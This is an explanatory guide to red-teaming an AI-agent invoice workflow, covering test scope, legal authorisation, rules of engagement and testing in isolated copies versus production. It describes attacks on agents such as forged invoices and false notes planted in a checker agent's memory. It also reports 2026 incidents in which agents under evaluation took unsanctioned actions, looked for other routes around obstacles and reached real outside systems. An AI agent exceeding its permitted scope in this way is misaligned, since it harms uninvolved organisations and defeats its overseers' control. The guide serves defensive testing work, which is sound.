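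The Alliance's guide divides the work into four phases. In preparation, the team defines scenarios, sets up protected environments and gathers its tools. In execution, it runs the tests step by step and keeps logs. In analysis, it identifies vulnerabilities and ranks them by severity. In reporting, it documents each test and proposes fixes. The preparation outline has no step for listing what testers must not touch, so a team should take that step from OWASP's guide. The Alliance's guide also warns that some of its methods are emerging practice, not yet established standards.

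OWASP's guide, dated 23 January 2025, covers generative AI in general and organises tests by the part of the system they examine:

1. The model phase covers the model alone, including bias and resistance to attack.
2. The implementation phase covers filters, instructions and the reference data the model looks up.
3. The system phase covers the surrounding software, infrastructure and suppliers.
4. The runtime phase covers people, business processes and interactions between AI components.

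Most tests of handoffs and whole workflows belong in the runtime phase, where testers check, for example, that an agent does not make decisions that require a person. They also check that they can trace the agent's actions back to the original input.

OWASP also discusses how much access to give testers. In a black-box test they have no inside knowledge, in a grey-box test they have some, and in an assumed-breach test they start as if they were an attacker already inside the system. OWASP says grey-box and assumed-breach tests may be more useful for systems deeply embedded in a business. Writing a false note directly into the checker agent's memory is an assumed-breach test, so the scope has to permit it explicitly.

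The two guides largely agree about agents, but this is weak evidence that their list is complete, because the guides are not independent. OWASP's runtime phase lists the same 12 categories and credits them to an unfinished guide on agent red teaming. The Alliance later developed its guide jointly with the OWASP AI Exchange.

### Scope for people and for agents

Attacking agents, like human testers, need to know the scope of the test. The attacking agent in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) talks to the target and chooses each move after reading the last reply. A human tester who finds an unlisted server can ask a colleague whether it is in scope, but an agent may continue without asking, so its instructions need to include the limits.

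Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, after its models had reached real systems during tests. It sets a rule that every prompt in a cybersecurity evaluation should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. The rule also covers evaluations that outside organisations run on unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Prompts should phrase the boundaries as instructions (Anthropic's example is "You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

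The difference matters when the environment is misconfigured. An agent told that it has no internet access may conclude that any website it reaches is part of the simulation. An instruction not to use the internet applies whether or not a connection exists. Anthropic says a false claim of this kind may have contributed to its incidents, and it has been rerunning the models in modified environments to learn more.

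Invented names can cause similar confusion. In one of the incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. A team that invents suppliers should check that no real company has the same names, and give the suppliers web and email addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing.

The agent must also be able to complete its task within the scope. Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm this beforehand, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible, as OpenAI's spreadsheet agent did. Removing a component from scope could make a task impossible, so someone should complete every task using only the permitted components before the tests begin.

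Attacking agents should receive the full scope, but agents under test, such as the three in the invoice workflow, should keep their usual instructions. If the team tells the payer agent that it is in a test and must not contact real suppliers, the team is no longer testing the agent that the company uses. Anthropic's rule does not cover this case, since it exempts customers who use models with their normal safeguards. Because the target agents are not given the scope, the team has to rely on the test environment to contain them.

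An attacking agent may ignore its instructions, so something else has to enforce them. Anthropic tells evaluators to give the scope to a monitor that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, alerts a person to any violation and ends the run. OWASP's penetration testing standard has 26 requirements on scope enforcement, including a check before each action and a fixed list of forbidden targets. It also requires software outside the model to enforce the list of permitted actions, so that an attacker who misleads the model cannot change the list.

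Software can check a scope only if the scope is in a format it can read. In April 2026, Hinotoi-agent, a contributor to the standard, added an optional template for rules of engagement in formats that both people and programs can use. If a team generates the testers' document, the monitor's rules and the attacking agent's instructions from one file, the three are less likely to conflict.

### A scope statement for the invoice workflow

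The company's statement might read as follows.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Find out whether an outsider with only an email account can cause a payment to a false account, whether a false note in the checker agent's memory affects later payments, and whether approvers notice a misleading summary |
| In scope | Test copies of the three agents, their tools, the code that starts them, the records they exchange, the checker agent's memory and the logs |
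| Stand-ins | Test mailbox, database of invented suppliers, and a simulation of the payment provider's service |
| Out of scope | All live systems, real suppliers, purchasing staff, the payment provider's own systems, the AI company's own systems, and anything else that this statement does not list |
| Permitted actions | Email invoices to the test mailbox; write false notes into the test memory; alter records between agents; show prepared payments to employees who have agreed to act as approvers |
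| Test accounts | Two outside senders, two approvers and ten suppliers, none with access to a live system |
| Time limits | 1 to 12 February 2027, on weekdays from 09:00 to 17:00 Central European Time; 30 minutes for each run |
| Stop conditions | Stop all runs and call the named contact if a message or payment request leaves the test environment, if real supplier data appears, or if an agent tries to reach an unlisted system |
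| Not tested | Accuracy of the live supplier database, tampering with the agents' software, floods of invoices, and the payment provider's fraud checks |

An attacking agent would be instructed to follow the same limits. It would have to send invoices only to the test mailbox, contact no other address or system, and stop and report if it found a connection to one.

The rule that anything unlisted is out of scope still allows open-ended exploration of the listed components. To follow a lead beyond those components, testers have to ask for a change to the scope.

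Using a provider's service does not give a customer permission to attack it. GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement*, the software company's public rules for its own testers, treats outside systems that GitLab uses for business as in scope but notes that they often require their owners' permission. The invoice team avoids the need for permission by simulating the payment provider's service, but it learns nothing about the provider's fraud checks. If those checks matter to the company's decision, the company will have to ask the provider for a joint test or for evidence from the provider's own assessments.

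## Who has to authorise the assessment before it begins?

Someone with authority over the system has to agree to the test before the tester sends the first email. A tester's forged invoice can be identical to a fraudster's, and this agreement is what makes the tester's lawful.

### Permission in computer-misuse law

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. One of its broadest offences is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information from it. This applies to any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means almost any machine on the internet. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if, for example, the offender acted for commercial advantage.

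The CFAA also makes it an offence to knowingly send a program, information or a command and so intentionally cause damage without authorisation, even if no break-in occurs. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Sending a forged invoice that leads an agent to corrupt payment records might therefore qualify, even though the supplier mailbox accepts email from anyone.

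The CFAA does not define "without authorization", but it defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person has no right to obtain or alter. According to The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022), the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that this does not cover people who are allowed to access data but do so for an improper purpose. A tester with permission to read the supplier database would not commit this offence by reading it out of curiosity, but could commit it by opening payroll records on the same server if the permission did not cover them.

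The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years, or ten if the person knowingly does something unauthorised and intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about impairing it. Under section 17, access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control it or has consent from someone who is. Consent from a manager who isn't entitled to control access therefore does not count. A tester who honestly relied on that consent may lack the knowledge that the offence requires, but might have to argue this after being arrested.

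The UK access offence applies if either the accused or the target computer was in the UK at the time. The fictional invoice company works on Central European Time, so it mainly needs advice on its own country's law. The UK Act would also matter if the company's test server were in London.

### When an agent exceeds its permission

Both laws apply to persons. The CFAA's definition of a person includes companies, governments and any "legal or other entity", but does not mention software. An AI agent is therefore an unlikely defendant, and a court would have to decide which people or companies behind it were responsible.

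The main difficulty is what those people intended or knew. Suppose a tester starts an attacking agent in an environment that everyone believes is closed, and the agent gets into a stranger's server. The tester did not intend the access or know about it, so on a plain reading neither country's access offence fits. That changes if the tester notices and lets the agent continue. The case is harder if the tester knew that agents had escaped from other environments and still skipped the checks. The UK rule on recklessness does not settle it, because recklessness concerns only the act's effects, and the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

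Under the UK offence of impairing a computer, doing an act includes causing someone or something else to do it, so a tester cannot avoid liability just by using a program. It is less clear whether a person who gives an agent a general goal "causes" every action the agent chooses, especially an action its instructions forbade.

Agents are sometimes not told what they must not do. The UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during a test in which they took 19 unsanctioned actions. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do there. Even if the agents stayed within the institute's permission, which is debatable, the institute could not have authorised access to outsiders' systems because it cannot give permission on their behalf.

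Victims can also sue under the CFAA, for instance if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. Losses include the cost of investigating, so an organisation could reach that sum by checking its systems after an agent strays into them. It would still have to prove a violation, which again raises the problem of intent. The CFAA also excludes claims for negligent design of software, which might protect a model's developer. Victims may still be able to sue under other laws, such as those on negligence.

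Recent reforms have not resolved these questions. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October 2026 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, but that does not determine who is liable for them. Testers and their clients should therefore agree in the contract who pays if an agent causes damage outside the test.

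### Who can give consent?

The team takes the component inventory from the scoping stage and records who controls each component and who may consent to testing it. Within one system, a cloud company may own the server, a software firm the program and a customer the data. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115) says that when part of a network belongs to someone else, that owner must usually consent in writing too. It takes a similar approach to systems that several organisations share.

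Access to data needs a separate check because permission to test a system does not necessarily include permission to read the data in it. NIST warns that testers may capture employees' personal data, or sensitive data that does not belong to the organisation, and says the legal department should address privacy before work begins. The invoice team avoids most of these problems by using fictional suppliers.

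The arrest of two testers in Iowa in 2019 shows what can happen when someone disputes the signatory's authority. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired them through the security firm Coalfire Labs. The testers, DeMercurio and Wynn (2026), say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the job covered computers and buildings, with physical tests at five locations. They set off an alarm at the closed Dallas County Courthouse and showed their written authorisation when deputies arrived.

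The men's lawyer, Diaz (2026), writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six officers from two agencies confirmed the men's story and told them they were free to go. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and decided within a minute to jail them. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that he insisted he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such work. The testers faced felony burglary charges, which prosecutors reduced to misdemeanours and eventually dropped. Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security* reports that the men sued, alleging wrongful arrest and defamation. They settled on 21 January 2026 for $600,000.

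DeMercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but the case settled without a court deciding whether the Judicial Branch could authorise a break-in at a county courthouse. Diaz, who was the testers' advocate, calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch, and the sheriff's reported claim to control the building supports that description. Diaz also says that the Judicial Branch distanced itself from the testers after the arrest, and that its legal immunity kept them from holding it to account in court.

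Testers should therefore ask where a signatory's authority comes from and who else might claim it. At the invoice company, the head of finance may run the payment process while the IT department controls the payer agent's account. If only one of them signs, the other could treat the test as an intrusion.

Secrecy makes such disputes more likely. The Judicial Branch had kept the Iowa test secret from law enforcement to get a realistic result. Under NIST's definition, testers can carry out covert testing without the IT staff's knowledge, but only with the full knowledge and permission of upper management. For physical tests, NIST also recommends a signed form that testers can show to police. The Coalfire testers' papers satisfied the first officers but could not settle who controlled the courthouse.

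### Terms of model providers, cloud hosts and connected services

Companies rent much of an AI system, and the rental terms may forbid tests that a company could run on its own machines. NIST warns that penetration tests over another company's network may look malicious to its security staff and may violate its policies. The team should read the current terms of the model provider, the cloud host and every connected service, and keep dated copies. It needs to know whether customers may attack their own applications, whether they must give notice, and whether traffic is limited.

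The team also needs to know whether a provider could suspend the account. If the test and the live workflow share one account, a suspension could stop the company from paying its real suppliers. The team should use a separate account for the test and ask whether suspending it would also affect the live one. If the terms are unclear, it is safer to get a written answer from the provider.

A provider's filters can also affect the results. Anthropic, for example, runs automatic classifiers on the inputs and outputs of its released models to block prohibited cyber activity. If a filter stops a forged invoice from reaching the reader agent, the result is valid as long as the live workflow has the same filter. But if the filter stops the testers' own attacking agent from writing the invoice, the testers have learned nothing about the workflow, because a fraudster could write the invoice by hand.

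Breaking a provider's terms is not necessarily a crime. Under a 2022 US Department of Justice policy, violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for federal charges. The provider could still close the account or sue.

### Models with reduced safeguards

Testers who need a commercial model without its usual filters have to get both the model and permission to use it from the developer. They also need the target owner's permission, because the developer cannot consent to an attack on someone else's network.

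Anthropic gives models with reduced cyber safeguards to outside evaluators and some early-access partners. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents of 2026 and has since resumed them. In August it asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices covering isolation, checks before each evaluation, explicit limits in prompts and live monitoring. A tester who wants internet access for an unreleased model has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

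Anthropic gives two reasons for the extra commitments. These testers work without the filters that normally block requests for things like malicious software. Cyber evaluations also reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and evaluators repeat them many thousands of times, so even a rare escape becomes likely.

The practices apply to partners who run cyber evaluations with their own software, environments or agents. Anthropic says it also follows them internally and is preparing similar ones for partners who use Claude Mythos 5, another model that runs without cyber safeguards. It does not say how it will check that outside testers keep their commitments or what will happen if they don't. A testing firm and its client should settle both points in their contract.

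The invoice company's agents use a released model with normal safeguards, so the company needs no such approval to test them. It would need approval if the testers wanted an attacking agent with the filters switched off. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its filters without asking the developer, so if the testers choose one, the company has to set the conditions itself.

### The rules of engagement

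The rules of engagement bring these permissions together. According to NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, they give testers authority for defined activities "without the need for additional permissions". They can do this only if the signatories had that authority to give. According to NIST, the rules, unlike an ordinary assessment plan, also authorise actions that the organisation's policies usually prohibit, such as attacks that compromise systems.

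SP 800-115 includes a template. The table lists its parts, with possible entries for the invoice workflow.

| Part of the template | What it records | Entry for the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Purpose, boundaries, assumptions and risks | Assumption: the simulated payment service cannot move money |
| Logistics | People, schedule, places and equipment | Names of testers and company contacts; 1 to 12 February 2027; the testers' machines and tools |
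| Communication | Meetings, conditions for halting, call list and process for resuming | A short call each morning; a telephone number that someone answers throughout testing hours |
| Targets | Systems that testers may test, and an "exclude list" | Test copies of the agents, their tools and memory; all live systems excluded |
| Execution | Permitted and forbidden activities, including changes to files | Testers may write false notes in the test memory and must delete them afterwards |
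| Data handling | How testers collect, store, send and destroy data | Encrypted transcripts, kept until the company has checked its repairs |
| Reporting | What testers report and how often | Serious findings the same day; a full report at the end |
| Signatures | Who accepts responsibility | At a minimum, the test team leader and senior management |

The guide predates AI agents, so the team has to add some items. The rules should name the exact model and version behind each agent, record whether its safeguards are on, and state who may change its instructions. They should also state who may read the transcripts, which describe successful attacks and may contain passwords.

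Under NIST's guidance, testers who want to depart from the rules need specific permission, normally in writing, from the original signatory or the person in command. Another employee cannot extend the scope by saying "go ahead" in a chat message. NIST also recommends logging the time, tool and commands for every test, which helps testers rebut a false accusation that they caused a fault.

### Stopping the test and confirming the start

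The rules name a main contact and a substitute on each side. NIST says the rules should state in advance whether testing stops if, for example, the testers discover a real intruder, and who may restart it. An agent can take many actions while people look for a manager, so the contact on duty needs authority to end the runs without asking anyone.

One person may not have all the access needed to stop the agents. When the AI Security Institute detected its agents' unauthorised actions, it ended the tests and quarantined the affected environments. Later that day, someone disabled access to the models for all users. Those steps require control over the test software, the network and the model accounts. At the invoice company, that control might be split among three people, who should all be on the call list. The list should also say who will notify an outside organisation if an agent reaches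 it.

Restarting an assessment should be harder than stopping it. NIST recommends that testers wait until the organisation has dealt with the incident and approved their return, though often only the affected systems need to stay out of use. The invoice team has chosen to stop all runs because several may share the same fault.

After the document is signed, further checks are needed before the test can start. On the first morning, the team leader should check that every signature is in place, that the contacts answer their telephones, and that the model and the providers' terms have not changed. Engineers confirm that the environment has passed its checks and that nobody is about to upgrade it, since NIST advises against testing while a system's security is changing. The company's contact then confirms the start and its time in writing.

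### Researchers without a contract

A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects outside researchers who look for weaknesses in a system without the owner's invitation, provided they meet certain conditions. The best-known US example is the Justice Department's 2022 policy, which directs federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the findings primarily to improve security. Searching for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

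The policy has large gaps. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) that the policy does not reduce the risk of civil suits or address state anti-hacking laws. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, it is also unclear how far the policy changes the department's approach to cases. The department has archived the announcement with a warning that the information may be outdated, so a researcher should check the current policy before relying on it.

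AI research only partly fits the definition. Testing whether a forged document can redirect a payment is a search for a security flaw, but testing whether an agent treats small suppliers unfairly may not be. A researcher who lets an attacking agent run unsupervised may also find it hard to argue that the work was designed to avoid harm.

The UK has been preparing a narrower protection. The government announced in May 2026 that it would amend the Computer Misuse Act. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing people briefed on the planned defence, reported that it would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation would qualify, and about 300 people, or 0.4% of the sector's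 workforce, held it. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

Accredited researchers would also have to carry out the tests themselves, not direct others to do so. The Record reports that the proposal did not address whether an AI agent's work would count. If a court treated an agent as someone acting for the researcher, the defence would fail for much automated testing. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* calls for a clear defence for good-faith vulnerability research and threat intelligence. An industry representative quoted in Computer Weekly argues that legal risk for defenders who use AI helps hostile actors, who face no such limits.

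The government is reportedly worried that a broad defence would give malicious actors legal cover. Companies have similar reasons to be cautious about offering safe harbours, in which they promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts. A company may be unable to tell a researcher's attack from a criminal's while it is happening, and a careless test on a live agent could expose customers' data. A company's promise also covers only its own claims. The invoice company could promise not to sue someone who tests its mailbox, but that promise would not bind its payment provider or the police.

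Informal assurances are even weaker. The Record describes a researcher who told a senior British police officer about accessing a criminal's network. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The first officers at the Iowa courthouse also reassured the testers. An outside researcher who wants to test the invoice workflow should ask the company for written permission or test a private copy.

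### Who signs for the invoice workflow?

The list below assumes that an outside firm does the testing and that a cloud company hosts the test environment.

| Person or organisation | What they agree to | Signature needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior manager responsible for information security | The whole assessment, including attacks that company policy normally forbids | Yes |
| Head of finance | Tests of the payment process and use of approvers' time | Yes |
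| Head of purchasing | Copying the structure of the supplier database, without its contents | Yes |
| Legal department | Privacy, liability and the choice of applicable law | Yes, to confirm its review |
| Test team leader, and a director of the testing firm | Staying within the rules, and the firm's share of liability | Yes |
| Each of the two approvers | Taking part in the test | Yes, on a separate consent form |
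| Cloud host | Attacks inside the rented test environment | If its terms require approval or are unclear |
| AI company | Hostile text sent through its model | If its terms require approval or are unclear, and always for reduced safeguards |
| Payment provider | Nothing, because the team simulates its service | No |

Approvers who have consented to a test know it is happening and may read the summaries more carefully than usual. The consent form can disclose that some payments will be wrong without identifying which, but the results may still overstate how alert the approvers normally are.

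The developers of the three agents should help write the rules, but their manager should not be the only person who signs for the company. NIST warns of a conflict of interest when the person who conducts an assessment also has to fix the problems they find, and a manager who would have to pay for the repairs has a similar reason to keep the scope small.

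## Why are the tests run outside production?

The invoice company wants to know how its live workflow would handle a forged invoice, but its testers will work on a copy because a successful test attack on production does real damage. Conditions in production also keep changing, which makes results hard to interpret. For these reasons, testers accept a copy even though it takes time to build and never matches the original exactly.

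### Six reasons to use a copy

Some of an agent's actions can't be undone. Even if testers in a live test put their own account number on a forged invoice so that they could return any payment, the agent might misread the number and pay a stranger, who might keep the money. Repeated runs add to the risk. If a forged invoice works 10% of the time, 100 live runs would produce about ten false payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval where an error would do serious harm, for example before an agent deletes critical records. In the invoice workflow, however, payments at or below the set sum go out without approval.

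Live systems also contain real personal data. The supplier mailbox may hold the names, home addresses and bank details of self-employed people. When the reader agent processes their invoices, the transcript records those details, and an outside testing firm may read and store them. A test aimed only at payments could therefore cause a privacy breach.

A test in production can also harm other users and outside companies that never agreed to it. If testers submit several forged invoices in one supplier's name, the checker agent might start sending that supplier's genuine invoices to staff for review, so the supplier gets paid late. The payment provider might mistake the test for fraud and freeze the company's account.

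False entries in a shared memory can outlast the test. Suppose testers plant a note in the live checker agent's memory saying that a supplier has changed banks, and forget to delete it. The agent may rely on the note for a real payment months later. Deleting the note may not be enough, because the agent may have written other notes based on it. Stored text can also spread quickly between agents. One of OpenAI's agents left a request for a missing file in the company's internal software service on 12 May 2026, and other agents began finding such notes the next day.

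Tests can disrupt a service even when no attack succeeds. Heavy use by OpenAI's agents made the same software service unavailable on 4 July. In the invoice workflow, a large number of test invoices could delay real ones or use up the company's quota with the model provider.

The last reason is that testers repeat each attack many times, and the runs are comparable only if they start from the same state. In production, a forged invoice might fail the second time just because the checker agent still has the first one in its memory, or because a purchasing clerk has updated the database. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the text it has already processed, and changes in its surroundings. Testers can't remove the randomness, but in a copy of the system they can control the other two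 by restoring the same saved state before every run.

### Why the risks grow with agents

These reasons matter less for a simple chatbot without tools or memory. It cannot make payments or carry false information into the next conversation, and a tester can start clean by opening a new one. A live test could still expose data or overload the service, but a person normally reads the chatbot's answer before acting on it, whereas an agent acts without that review. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that their tools may operate outside the monitored area.

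Linking agents makes the damage harder to contain and repair. The joint guidance describes a fictional procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. These actions look legitimate in the logs because a trusted agent carried them out. Testers who caused this in production would have to find every altered contract and unauthorised payment, and every decision other agents had based on them, without being able to rely on the logs to identify them.

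The invoice workflow is smaller but has the same problem. One false record from the reader agent could lead to a payment, a misleading summary and a new note in the checker agent's memory. Linked agents can also catch each other's mistakes, and the guidance recommends approval by several agents for moderately risky actions. But a red-team assessment is meant to find cases where these checks fail, so testers cannot rely on them to prevent harm.

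### What the joint government guidance recommends

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The agencies advise: "Deploy sandbox environments to test agent behaviour before production deployment." They also recommend red-team exercises and chaos testing, in which testers deliberately cause faults to see how a system handles them. Evaluators should vary the agent's autonomy, its tools and the presence of other agents, which is much easier in a copy than in a system that staff are using.

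The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, gradually giving them more access and independence. Continuous evaluation should determine when to extend or withdraw an agent's access. The invoice company could begin by letting the agents process real invoices while staff make all the payments. In a second phase, the payer agent could prepare payments to a few suppliers, with a person approving each one. Small payments would go out without approval only in a later phase. The guidance does not specify how well a system must perform before moving to the next phase, so the company would have to set its own thresholds.

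The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice rules out the invoice workflow, which handles bank details and moves money. A company that goes ahead anyway has more reason to test the workflow thoroughly first.

The guidance also recommends regular penetration tests and red-team exercises after deployment, so it does not present a sandbox as sufficient. It does not specify whether these later tests should use the live system or a copy. It acknowledges that existing evaluations capture real conditions only partially, and that agents may behave differently under evaluation. The agencies' advice is expert judgement, supported by reasoning and invented scenarios rather than measurements, so it does not show how much harm separate testing prevents.

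### The case for testing live systems

A copy can differ from the live system in permissions, data and connections, and any of these differences can hide a fault. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission decisions that it stored at start-up. An attacker exploits them to reach functions that should require a new check each time. Restarting a copy before every run makes the runs comparable, but it can also hide problems that develop slowly. Engineers who do this might miss the agent's fault because the stored decisions never have time to become outdated.

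Invented data may also be too tidy. A real supplier database may contain duplicate entries, old bank accounts and several spellings of one name, any of which might lead the checker agent to accept a false match. The copy of the workflow may be out of date if another department has since connected a new tool to the live one.

OpenAI argues in its August 2026 report on the July incident that checking a production system once is not enough, because people make mistakes and several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap. It urges organisations to use their own attacking agents to continuously test production's "security invariants", properties that should always hold. In the invoice workflow, one invariant might be that the payer agent's account cannot change the supplier database.

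OpenAI sells AI models, so it has a commercial interest in this recommendation, and it describes its own continuous testing of research environments as a work in progress. Still, its point about change applies whoever does the testing. If the invoice company tests a copy in February and changes the live permissions in March, the February results may no longer hold.

A live test can also be kept secret, so that people are not more alert than usual. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets detailed standards for live tests in finance, calls for secrecy for this reason. Agents may also act differently if they recognise an artificial environment. Moving the test to production removes some of the clues, although an odd invoice may still seem like a test to them.

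A test copy that lacks one of the live safeguards can, like an inaccurate stand-in, make a system look worse than it is. In OpenAI's public products, a second model reviews an agent's tool calls when they need elevated permissions, but the agents in the incident ran without it. Preliminary experiments with records from the incident suggest that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

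### The European rules for live tests

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial firms to carry out "threat-led penetration testing" on the live systems that support their critical or important functions. They must do this at least every three years, although authorities can change the interval. The testing is closer to a red-team assessment than to an ordinary penetration test, because the testers imitate attackers who might really target the firm.

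The European Commission's standards apply to systemically important banks, among others, and to payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two calendar years. An authority can exempt a firm if its importance or risks do not justify a test. The invoice company is not a financial firm, but its payment provider might be large enough to be covered.

The method comes from the European Central Bank (ECB)'s *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025) explains how significant institutions, the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, should apply the framework to their DORA tests.

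In addition to these live tests, DORA requires most financial firms to test all systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. It explicitly requires live systems only for the threat-led tests, so a firm can find and repair many faults outside production before testers attack its production systems.

The rules state that live tests can crash systems and damage or disclose data. Each firm therefore forms a small control team that knows about the test and manages its risks. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. Testers may not deliberately interrupt critical functions, make uncontrolled changes to data or add systems to the scope without permission. The table lists the other main safeguards and how well each would suit a live test of AI agents.

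| Safeguard in the financial rules | How well it suits AI agents |
|---|---|
| The firm checks beforehand that it has backups and can restore its systems | Partly: a backup can restore a database or an agent's memory, but cannot recall a payment or an email |
| The firm's management and the authority approve the scope, and the control team and the authority approve the test plan | Partly: approval covers what testers send, but nobody can be sure how the agents will respond |
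| An outside team has a manager with at least five years' experience and two testers with at least two years each | Partly: that experience may not include any work with agents |
| Outside testers have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence | Well, if the policy also covers damage by an agent that behaves unexpectedly |
| Testers report at least weekly | Poorly: an agent can make many payments between reports |
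| The control team can halt the test at any time | Well, if software can detect a problem and stop the agents immediately |
| Testers use kill switches tied to the scope and dates | Well, because a switch does not depend on predicting what an agent will do |
| Testers remove their tools and help to restore systems afterwards | Partly: they may not know everything that the agents changed |

### Do these safeguards work when behaviour varies?

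The main difficulty is that a successful rehearsal is weaker evidence about an agent than about ordinary software. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in 20 rehearsals is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Even with an approved plan and a clean rehearsal, a live test of 100 runs would still have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one harmful action.

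Under the ban on uncontrolled changes, a human tester can agree not to alter payment records, but cannot promise that the payer agent won't alter them after reading a forged invoice. The company would need technical limits on the agent as well as a promise from the tester.

The financial rules already deal with unpredictable behaviour, because they test people as well as computers. The European Commission requires the control team to consider the risk that the firm's own defenders will interrupt critical activities or corrupt data while responding to the test. The team manages this risk by following events and stepping in when a response goes too far. The same approach could work for agents, but software would have to do much of the supervising, because agents act too quickly for a manager to telephone, as they could with people.

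Financial supervisors have not clearly settled the question. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter from the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board to the heads of large banks, calls DORA's requirements "highly relevant and valid" as AI makes attacks faster. It recommends that banks thoroughly assess AI tools that scan for vulnerabilities before using them, with adequate safeguards and human oversight. But the letter mainly concerns attackers and defenders who use AI, and does not explain how a bank should conduct a live test of its own agents.

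To test the invoice workflow live, the company would therefore have to add automatic monitoring and strict limits on the agents' actions, such as a provider-enforced cap on total payments.

### Arrangements between a copy and production

Testers can also combine the two approaches. The ECB allows firms to add pre-production, test, backup and recovery systems to the scope of a live test if this does not weaken the test of critical functions. Engineers keep a pre-production, or staging, copy similar to the live system and use it to check changes before release. The invoice team could give its staging copy the same permission settings as the live workflow but different passwords. It could reset the copy before most runs, but sometimes leave it running for several weeks to look for faults that take time to develop.

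The company can use test accounts for a limited check of the live system. It could add a fictional supplier to its live database, with a bank account that the company owns, and have the payer agent send it one euro. This would show whether the real permissions and connections work as expected. The company would need to tell the payment provider about the test, and the payment cap would limit the loss if the agent paid someone else. Testing with a forged invoice is riskier because the invoice is designed to make the agents misbehave.

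When several financial firms share a technology provider, a live test for one firm could harm the provider's other customers. DORA, as published on EUR-Lex, allows a pooled test in this situation. The provider contracts with an outside tester, and several of the firms take part, with one of them directing the test. Companies that share a payment provider could agree to run a similar test. The invoice company might then get answers to its questions about fraud checks without each customer attacking the service separately.

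A firm can also give up secrecy to make a live test safer. Under the European Commission's standards, testers and defenders may work together openly, known as purple teaming, if a covert test threatens serious disruption and cannot otherwise continue. This is a last resort and needs the authority's approval. The test then gives weaker evidence of whether staff would notice a real attack, but the defenders can watch each step and intervene. For the invoice company, an open exercise would suit a check of live permissions. Tests that plant false notes in the checker agent's memory should stay in the copy, because even an attentive defender may miss some of what the agent later writes as a result.

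## What went wrong in the 2026 tests that reached real systems?

In 2026, AI agents under test attacked people and organisations that had no part in the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have each published a detailed account. All the cases they describe happened during capability evaluations with reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often an invoice agent would misbehave in ordinary use. They are better evidence of how test environments fail and of what a persistent agent may do next.

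Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

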